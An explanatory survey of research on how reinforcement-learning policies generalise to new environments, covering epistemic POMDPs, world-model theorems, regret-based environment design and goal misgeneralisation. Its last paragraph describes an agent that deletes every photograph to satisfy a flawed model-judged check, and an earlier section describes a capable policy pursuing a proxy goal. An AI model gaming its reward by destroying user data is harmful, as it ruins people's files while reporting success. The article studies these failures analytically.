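An agent that always opens the door most likely to hide the prize finds it immediately half the time and otherwise opens the same wrong door forever.

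If the agent has no memory, it can do better by choosing at random. When it opens a door with probability q on each try, it takes 1/q tries on average to find a prize behind that door. Its overall average is therefore

0.5/q₁ + 0.3/q₂ + 0.2/q₃.

The average number of tries is lowest when the probability q of opening each door is proportional to the square root of the probability that the prize is behind it. This gives q values of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and an average of (√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)², or about 2.90 tries. Opening all the doors with equal probability takes 3 tries on average, and so does opening each door with the probability that the prize is behind it.

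An agent with memory can open the doors from most to least likely and never repeat one. It needs only 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 tries on average.

Each possible location of the prize is a separate environment, where the optimal policy is to open the right door straight away. The best memoryless policy isn't optimal in any of the three, and the same can be true of the best policy with memory. Suppose the agent can look through a window to see where the prize is, and looking counts as half a try. Looking first takes 1.5 tries in total, which is better than 1.7 but still half a try more than the optimal policy takes in each environment.

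### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), who derived the rules for the last two door-opening policies, argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that any policy trained on a limited number of levels faces this kind of problem. They imagine a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works in 95% of zoos, or read a hand-drawn map. The map always shows the right enclosure, and with enough practice the robot reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, even though that was the worse method in every zoo where it trained.

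The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the usual sense nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is the correct rule for reading maps. Ghosh and colleagues treat this missing knowledge as a hidden state, and call the resulting problem an **epistemic POMDP** (a POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, and "epistemic" refers to knowledge). It works as follows:

1. Start with a prior over possible environments, and update it on everything seen in training.
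2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the updated probabilities.
3. Let the policy act in that environment until the episode ends, without telling it which one it is in.

Each environment drawn in step 2 is a complete hypothesis, such as a rule for reading all possible maps, rather than a single zoo. If the prior is correct, a policy's average value in this problem equals its expected value at test time, so the best policy for new levels is the one with the highest weighted average. The same holds under maximum expected value, and in both cases a bad prior can lead to choosing the wrong policy.

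A policy that is optimal in nearly all the possible environments can still do badly on average. In a simple case from Ghosh and colleagues, an agent chooses at every step between staying, which earns a reward of 0, and switching. Suppose the agent is in one of two environments. Switching earns 1 in the first, which has a probability of 99%, and −199 in the second. Always switching is then optimal with probability 99%, but its average reward is −1 per step. Choosing between the two actions with equal probability averages −0.5, and always staying averages 0.

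Ghosh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent guesses which of ten labels fits a picture of clothing. It loses a point for each wrong guess until it gets the label right or has made 20 guesses. They trained a policy on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a method that uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. When this policy got a new picture wrong, it kept guessing the same wrong label. On new pictures, it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and an agent that eliminated labels one by one, although all three did equally well on the training pictures.

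Always choosing the most likely label would be the best policy if the agent had only one guess per picture, as in ordinary image classification. It loses reward here because the agent gets more guesses and doesn't use them to try other labels.

Encouraging a policy to act randomly everywhere doesn't reliably fix this problem. An agent should walk straight to the exit in a maze like those it trained on, but it may do better to wander in an unfamiliar one. An entropy bonus rewards random actions in both mazes, regardless of how uncertain the agent is. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

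### An ensemble on Procgen

Calculating the probability of every possible environment is impractical for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate these probabilities with a method called LEEP. It draws several overlapping samples from the training levels and trains a separate policy on each. LEEP then combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives each action and rescaling these values so that they add up to 1. If one policy goes left at a fork with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, the highest values are 0.9 for left and 0.8 for right, so the combined policy goes left about 53% of the time. During training, LEEP penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

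LEEP, which trains an ensemble of policies, was compared with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on four Procgen games, using an ensemble of four. Over five random seeds, LEEP earned clearly more reward on new levels in three of the games and about the same in the fourth, and its generalisation gap was smaller in all four. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it had started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

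The penalty and the method of combining policies both seem to matter. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and averaging the policies' probabilities worked worse than taking their maximum.

This is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps in games with a large gap, and Ghosh and colleagues chose these four games because they have one. They acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent all the environments that fit the training levels. Their theory for LEEP also covers only memoryless policies, which need at least 2.90 tries on average at the three doors.

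### Shifted environments and limited practice

A policy may fail because the new environments differ systematically from those it was trained on, or because it had too little training even for environments of the same kind. Qian, Storkey and He (2026) separate these causes in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They score each action by how much value it gives up compared with the best action in the true environment, assuming perfect play afterwards. In the three-door example, each wrong door wastes one try.

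If the environment responds only to actions, these losses add up over an episode to the policy's regret in that environment, so scoring single actions gives the same total as scoring the policy. The standard is severe, though, because it compares the agent with somebody who knows where the prize is. Even an agent that opens the doors in the best possible order incurs a loss whenever the prize isn't behind the first door.

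The difference between the losses in deployment and those in training has two parts. For an episode of H steps, the part due to changes in the environment is at most

L × H × (shift in starting states) + L × (K + 1) × H² × (shift in transitions),

where L measures how sharply values change from one state to a similar one, and K how strongly a change in transitions affects which states the agent reaches. Each shift is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If episodes become twice as long, the allowance for different starting states doubles and the allowance for different transitions quadruples, since small deviations have more time to accumulate.

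The second part depends on how flexible the learner's estimates are and how many episodes it has trained on. Qian and colleagues' upper bound on this part includes a term that doesn't shrink with more training, so the bound can't guarantee that the gap will close.

The experiments used DQN agents on two small grid tasks, one with a taxi and one with a path along a cliff. As expected, larger shifts from the training environment hurt performance more. Techniques that keep the network's estimates simple and random variation in the training environment both helped. Both tasks are far less varied than a Procgen game, so these results are more a check on the theory than evidence about large agents.

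### Whether robust agents need causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that generalises well, with low regret after a wide enough range of changes to its environment, must have learned a causal model of that environment. Such a model describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

The umbrella problem shows how someone could extract such knowledge from an agent's choices. With the original utilities, the walker should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50%. Suppose somebody will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, and the walker knows q. If he starts taking the umbrella when q passes 0.375, an observer can work out, without seeing the weather, that the natural chance of rain must be 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

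Richens and Everitt's proof applies this idea to every variable that influences the agent's utility. It uses "local interventions", which change one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value. It also uses random mixtures of these interventions and finds those at which the agent's choice switches. For almost all decision problems of the kind they consider, an optimal agent's choices then determine the whole causal model. If the agent has a small regret, its choices determine only an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links.

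Learning correlations alone isn't enough for an agent to keep doing well when its environment changes. A walker who has learned only that low barometer readings go with rain would take an umbrella after seeing somebody push the needle down. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent needs an approximate causal model to keep its regret low across many such changes. They also prove that such a model is enough to find a low-regret policy after a change, for any goal defined over the same variables.

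The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent must do well after interventions on all the environment's variables. A Procgen policy faces a much easier test, since its new levels come from the same generator, so the theorem doesn't show that it needs a full causal model.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with an unknown change is harder, so it can't require less knowledge.
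- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This holds for carrying an umbrella but not for walking through a maze. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.

An agent that already has a causal model can also plan for a change it hasn't been told about. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent tracks the probability of each combination of current state and change that may have occurred, and updates these probabilities as it acts. The planning problem keeps the mathematical form that standard POMDP methods rely on.

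### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. In *General agents contain world models*, they prove that one can recover a world model from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals with many steps. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

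Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes and closes again after each opening. A robot must press a button and then push the door 20 times. Pressing red bets that the door will open at most k times, and pressing blue bets that it will open more than k times. The probability of at most 5 openings is about 42%, and the probability of at most 6 is about 61%. A competent robot therefore presses blue when k is 5 and red when k is 6. From this switch near 6 out of 20, an observer can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time.

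Let P be the true probability of a transition, and suppose the agent can pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in a row. If its success rate is always at least 1 − δ times the best attainable one, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the sticky door, with δ = 0.1, this error bound is about 0.10 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500. If n is 5,000, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must have a model accurate to within 0.03.

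Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a world model. For example, a robot whose goal is to open a door on its next move should push, however likely or unlikely that is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption and makes its error bound useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

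An agent needs less knowledge to do well with new goals than to do well in changed environments. If a lamp and a heater always turn on together, the agent can predict the room's next state without knowing whether one controls the other. If somebody rewires the lamp, the agent needs to know this to predict the next state.

### Objections and later results

The 2025 theorem assumes a deterministic agent that observes everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that randomising does not let agents avoid learning about their environment if their success rate is always more than half the best attainable. The proof needs this condition because an agent that presses red or blue by tossing a coin already achieves half the best rate, and its choices contain no information about the environment.

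Cifuentes's extension to hidden states applies even if all the states look the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so after its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it has completed enough attempts. It may achieve a goal without noticing. He points out that the result might be false if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, the agent might not need to know the hidden environment at all.

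*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low average regret instead of doing well at every goal, which fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues better. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75% of the time. An agent whose success rate is 5% below the best attainable (71.25% instead of 75%) chooses the wrong side at most 7.5% of the time, so its choices still reveal a lot about which side is more likely to win.

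Nayebi shows that agents that don't observe everything need memory to achieve low regret. If two histories require different bets, the agent must store something that distinguishes them, just as the agent that needs 1.7 tries must remember which doors it has opened. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* covers the case where the agent isn't told its task, so anything it knows about the environment beyond the current observation must be in its memory.

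None of these agents has to know everything about its environment. An agent can know that a door opens on 30% of pushes and 50% of pulls without knowing whether a door that stayed shut when pushed would have opened when pulled. Nayebi also stresses that performance on a set of tasks can force an agent to learn only what those tasks test. This is the argument's main weakness as a claim about practical agents, because the goals used in the proofs test knowledge of probabilities almost directly, which few everyday tasks do.

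Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. Their theorem supports this, for the goals they consider, in the sense that a general policy must encode a lot of information about its environment. They acknowledge that the designer doesn't necessarily have to build in a separate model, and that the agent may not use one to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

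Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a GPT model, the type of network behind many chatbots, that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. This suggests that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves, at least in a small world that follows fixed rules.

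### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents, including ones built on language models, in interactive games that come without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, so it needs to remember what it has already tried, as in the three-doors example.

A language model can play such a game only through a harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions. Suppose a model scores 60% with one harness and 95% with another that keeps more of the model's earlier attempts in view.

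Measuring a generalisation gap would require comparing either score with a matching score on games the model had trained on. The 35-point difference between the two scores is between two policies, because the harness affects how much of the history reaches the model. A buyer who wants to know how an agent will do in new environments therefore needs a score for the model together with the harness it will run in.

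## Training on the environments where a policy does worst

One way to make a policy cope with unfamiliar levels is to choose its training levels more carefully.

The simplest method is **domain randomisation**. The designer fixes a distribution over levels, draws new levels from it throughout training, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward on average. This maximises expected value, with each level weighted by its probability under the distribution, so a rare kind of level hardly affects the result.

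In **unsupervised environment design**, the designer specifies only what can vary, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. A program then uses the policy's performance to choose levels during training. The program is usually an adversary that looks for levels where the policy has high regret.

### Impossible levels

An adversary could instead look for levels where the policy earns the least. In a maze, it can do this most reliably by walling in the goal, since the agent then earns 0 whatever it does. The agent learns nothing from such a level, because no action earns more than any other. The best policy also earns 0 there, so the regret is 0 and an adversary that maximises regret has no reason to choose the level.

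*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compared a reward-minimising adversary with a regret-maximising one on a simulated hopping robot. Each adversary pushed on the robot's joints, weakly at first and then harder over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the reward-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the regret-maximising adversary left the task possible.

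An adversary that minimises reward corresponds to maximin, and one that maximises regret corresponds to minimax regret. Dennis and colleagues show that this connection is general. In a finite problem, any ranking of deterministic policies that meets two weak conditions can be expressed as a ranking by average reward over levels, if the distribution of levels may depend on the policy. Choosing a decision rule is therefore nearly the same problem as choosing training levels.

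They also argue that minimax regret suits tasks with a clear line between success and failure. Suppose there are five levels, and a score of 75 or more is a success. One policy scores 75 in every level. Each of five others scores 0 in a different level and 100 in the other four. An equally weighted average favours those five, which average 80, but minimax regret picks the policy that always succeeds, because its largest regret is 25 instead of 100. This result depends on comparing only deterministic policies. An agent that picks one of the other five at random has an expected score of 80 in every level and so a regret of only 20, which means minimax regret would prefer it even though it fails a fifth of the time.

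### How PAIRED works

Calculating regret exactly requires the best attainable reward in each level, which is usually unknown. The algorithm that Dennis and colleagues introduced, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to use, and the antagonist is there for comparison. In the maze experiments, each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level on a 13 × 13 grid by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks of wall.
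2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. (In some runs, the two agents simply learned to earn more reward.)

If the antagonist earns 0, 0.7 and 0.8 in three attempts and the protagonist earns 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimated regret is the antagonist's best reward minus the protagonist's average, or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the goal is walled in, both agents earn 0 and so does the adversary.

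An agent that reaches the goal after M of the T steps allowed earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T. With 250 steps allowed, the antagonist earns 0.82 in a maze it solves in 50 steps and 0.46 in one it solves in 150. If the protagonist fails in both, regret is higher in the first maze. The adversary therefore does best by proposing the easiest mazes that the protagonist can't yet solve, and it has to make them harder as the protagonist improves.

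Dennis and colleagues tested the trained protagonists on hand-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a reward-minimising adversary and 0% for those trained with domain randomisation. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Blocks scattered at random rarely form long corridors, so agents trained with domain randomisation had little practice with them.

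In theory, PAIRED can produce a minimax regret policy if training reaches a point where the protagonist can't improve, and the adversary and antagonist can't improve even by changing together. Training may never reach such a point, and the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If neither agent can solve a difficult maze, the estimated regret is 0, and the adversary earns no reward for proposing that maze. The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Two identical agents that earn 0.8 half the time and 0 otherwise will usually have an estimated regret of about 0.4.

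### Storing and editing levels

Learning to build good levels is itself hard. When Dennis and colleagues tried another way of placing blocks that let the adversary fill the whole grid, the average length of the paths agents could solve was about 2 instead of 15. They suspect that an untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes this way and so had no regret to learn from.

Two later methods start from randomly generated levels instead. In robust prioritised level replay (robust PLR), which Jiang and colleagues published in 2021, the policy tries new random levels without training on them. The adversary stores the levels with the highest estimated regret, and the policy trains only on those. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues published in 2022, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels that have high regret.

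ACCEL assumes that regret changes gradually as a level changes, as *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) spells out. This is often reasonable, but adding a single wall can block the only route to the goal. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that PAIRED can match the two later methods with some changes, such as bonuses for acting more randomly and training agents to imitate each other.

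### The mouse and the cheese

Researchers developed these methods mainly to make policies more capable in new levels. But a capable policy can still pursue the wrong goal in a new level, a problem called **goal misgeneralisation**. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) ask whether regret-based training can prevent this.

The main example is a mouse in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all the training levels, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour and the same reward. If the mouse learns to go to the corner and the cheese is later somewhere else, it runs efficiently to the corner and ignores the cheese. If it had just become less competent, it would get lost or bump into walls.

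Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the intended goal the true goal and the other a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best attainable reward for the true goal. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. But if walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns 0 for the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing.

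### Two theorems

Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and the best policy averages 0.9 on both kinds of level. A policy that always goes to the corner also averages 0.9 on the other 99%. If it earns nothing on the distinguishing levels, its overall average is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best. If training stops once a policy is within 0.02 of the optimum, it can stop at this policy, which would earn 0 if every level after training were distinguishing.

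An adversary that maximises regret would choose only distinguishing levels for the corner policy, which has a regret of 0.9 on those levels. The best policy has no regret, so the corner policy fails if training has to bring the largest regret to within 0.02 of the lowest possible.

The two theorems generalise this example. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, β the larger share after training, and ε the tolerance.

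- **Average reward:** if α is no greater than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, and then pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training while falling more than βC short of the best average for the true goal.
- **Regret:** if a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average after training is at most ε below the best, whatever the new distribution of levels.

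The second theorem holds because the adversary could have chosen the new distribution. If the policy can see the whole level, the lowest possible regret is 0, so a policy that passes the regret test has a regret of at most ε under every distribution. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution passes the test.

The first theorem shows only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, not that training will find one. The second theorem's test is much stricter at the same tolerance, because a policy must keep its regret below 0.02 in every level rather than just keep its average shortfall below 0.02. The second theorem doesn't establish how much training a policy would need to pass this test.

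Adding distinguishing levels to a fixed distribution also helps, but less. In the example, once these levels make up more than about 2.2% of training, a policy that fails in all of them can't pass. But even at 10%, a policy can fail in 22% of these levels and still pass.

### What happened in the experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games in which the policy sees the whole grid:

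| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Mostly non-distinguishing levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

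In the third game, opening each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key helps when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the policies on distinguishing levels. Each policy trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in keys and chests. Domain randomisation trained on levels drawn directly from the distribution. Robust PLR and ACCEL also drew random levels from it, but selected which ones to keep for training. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

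Robust PLR and ACCEL each measured regret in two ways. The practical one subtracts the policy's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has earned there. The other, the "oracle", calculates the best attainable reward exactly. This is simple when the mouse only has to take the shortest path to some cheese, but in keys and chests it means checking 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect things.

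Policies trained with domain randomisation followed the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys games, and about 1% in the dish game. The policies that followed the wrong goal were still competent, since they did well on non-distinguishing levels and successfully pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of random levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one random level in 100,000. With the paper's settings, that share gives only about 15 distinguishing levels in a training run, but ACCEL could make many edited copies of each. Robust PLR can only replay the levels it has found, and with the practical estimate it was the least robust of the regret-based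 methods overall.

Training for longer with domain randomisation was a poor substitute for the regret-based methods. In the dish game with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour as training continued past 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps didn't make it as robust as most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps (around 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games), because they also tried out levels that they didn't train on.

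The dish game had a built-in bias towards the proxy goal. The policy's observation repeated the dish's position in six layers but gave the cheese's position in only one. When both had one layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust when few levels distinguished the two goals. The experiments therefore show what happens when the proxy goal is easy to learn, and domain randomisation may do better when it isn't.

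Reward-minimising adversaries failed here too. In most runs of the corner game, about 80% of the levels they stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner. The policies did badly even on non-distinguishing levels.

### When regret-based training still fails

The designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal in advance, but the adversary must be able to find levels that expose it. When the training distribution had no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any, the regret-based methods also learned the wrong goal. Letting ACCEL move the cheese freely, or change the numbers of keys and chests, solved this even when none of the levels in the training distribution were distinguishing. In another test, the distinguishing training levels had cheese only in a small region around the corner. Regret-based training still taught some policies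 to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while domain randomisation never did.

If nobody can produce a distinguishing level before deployment, the designer needs another approach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and request instructions from an expert.

The reward must also be right in those levels. Suppose the cheese is occasionally poisoned and the designer wants the mouse to leave it, but the program still gives a reward of 1 for eating it. Under domain randomisation, the mouse rarely encounters this mistake. An adversary would measure high regret whenever the mouse left the poisoned cheese, and would keep proposing such levels until the mouse ate it. Regret-based training therefore amplifies incorrect rewards in rare cases as effectively as correct ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases, and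 suggest treating the true goal as uncertain there.

A poor regret estimate caused the clearest failure in the experiments. In keys and chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, because it spends its time collecting keys. The practical estimate is based on one chest being the best attainable result, so the estimated regret is 0 instead of 2. Lucky runs are more common in levels with ten chests, so the adversary tends to select those levels. ACCEL then edits them to produce more like them, which may be why it did even worse than robust PLR.

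If an imperfect adversary comes within δ of the highest possible regret, the theory's bound on the shortfall rises from ε to ε + δ. This is reassuring if δ is 0.01, but δ is about 0.9 for an adversary that misses every distinguishing level in the cheese example.

### Regret that no policy can remove

The second theorem also assumes that the policy can see the level. If it can't, every policy may have some regret, as with the prize behind one of three doors. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can stop an agent from learning.

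In their example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal hidden at the left or right end. The agent earns 1 if it turns toward the goal and −1 if it doesn't. The best it can do is toss a coin, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1 in both versions. The other levels are ordinary mazes, where the agent sees what it needs to find the goal and earns 0.9 for reaching it, so its regret is at most 0.9.

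A regret-maximising adversary will therefore propose only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The agent has nothing more to learn from them, and it never practises on ordinary mazes. An agent that turns left or right with equal probability in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze still has a minimax regret policy, because its largest regret is 1 and no policy can make that lower.

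Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by adding a gap to the permitted shortfall. The gap is the lowest achievable maximum regret minus the unavoidable regret in the levels the agent meets after training. If those levels are ordinary mazes, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. The best reward in those mazes is 0.9, so the permitted shortfall exceeds it and the theorem guarantees nothing.

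Beukman and colleagues propose a refinement that minimises regret in stages:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels that the adversary chooses against it.
2. Fix what the policy does in every situation that can come up in those levels.
3. Set those levels aside and minimise the largest regret over the rest, changing only what the policy does in other situations.
4. Repeat until every level has had its turn.

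The agent can learn to solve ordinary mazes without changing what it does in T-mazes, because the two look different. Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage keeps the original guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining levels. But if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze for its first few steps, the agent must keep its old behaviour for those steps, even where another choice would be better.

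The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this procedure with a series of level stores. One test was a game with 64 levers, where the right lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. In some levels the agent can see which lever is right. In the others it can't, and all rewards are multiplied by ten. Guessing in the second kind of level earns about −9.7 on average, a regret of about 19.7, while regret in the first kind is at most 2. Robust PLR therefore trained almost entirely on levels where the agent had to guess, and it failed on levels where the agent could see the right lever. ReMiDi guessed just as well and also pulled the right lever every time it could see which one it was.

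ReMiDi also did better than robust PLR on mazes and on four simulated walking robots. Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to contain regret that no policy could remove, and they say such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. Their implementation also requires knowing which observations can occur in each level, and that is hard to work out in a complicated environment.

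They think one reason the problem has been rare is that earlier methods measured regret badly. Better estimates could therefore help in some environments and hurt in others. In keys and chests, calculating regret exactly led the adversary to the levels that mattered, but in the T-mazes it would keep the adversary on levels where the agent has nothing left to learn.

### Better estimates and learnability

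Recent work has tried to estimate regret more accurately. One common substitute for regret, positive value loss, measures how far the rewards in a level exceed the agent's own value estimates. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in the level, and also scores levels by whether training on them helps the agent on other levels. In the paper's experiments, the first addition made the training levels get harder more quickly, and the second brought further gains.

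In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem gets worse as environments grow. They propose a new estimate and a level generator that gets more frequent feedback while it builds a level. In their tests, the combination consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments.

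Another approach is to choose levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, instead of using regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by this standard, called learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability p, a common score is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is ½ and is 0 for levels that are impossible or already mastered.

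This score doesn't require an estimate of the best attainable reward, but it has weaknesses. An agent that tosses a coin in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest possible score even though the agent can't improve there. If a mouse always goes to the corner and never reaches the cheese, its success rate p is 0, so the level scores the same as an impossible one, whereas exact regret would single it out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation, although they thought it might help if it led to more training on distinguishing levels.

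### Language-model agents

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) connects PAIRED to training language models that reason at length and agents that operate computers. It treats regret and learnability as two ways to keep tasks near the limit of a model's ability.

ZeroGUI, which Yang and colleagues described in 2025, uses a model that handles both images and text to propose tasks for an agent based on what is on a computer screen. The model then estimates the agent's reward from screenshots of the attempt. This reduces the need for people to write a check for every task or demonstrate how to do it.

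It also makes it harder to be sure the reward is right. Suppose the task is to remove duplicate photographs from a folder, and the judging model counts any folder without duplicates as a success, including an empty one. An agent that deletes everything gets the full reward. A careful agent that runs out of time with one duplicate left gets no reward, so its estimated regret is as high as it can be. If a regret-maximising adversary chose the tasks, it would keep setting this one until the agent reliably passed, and deleting everything is the quickest way to pass.
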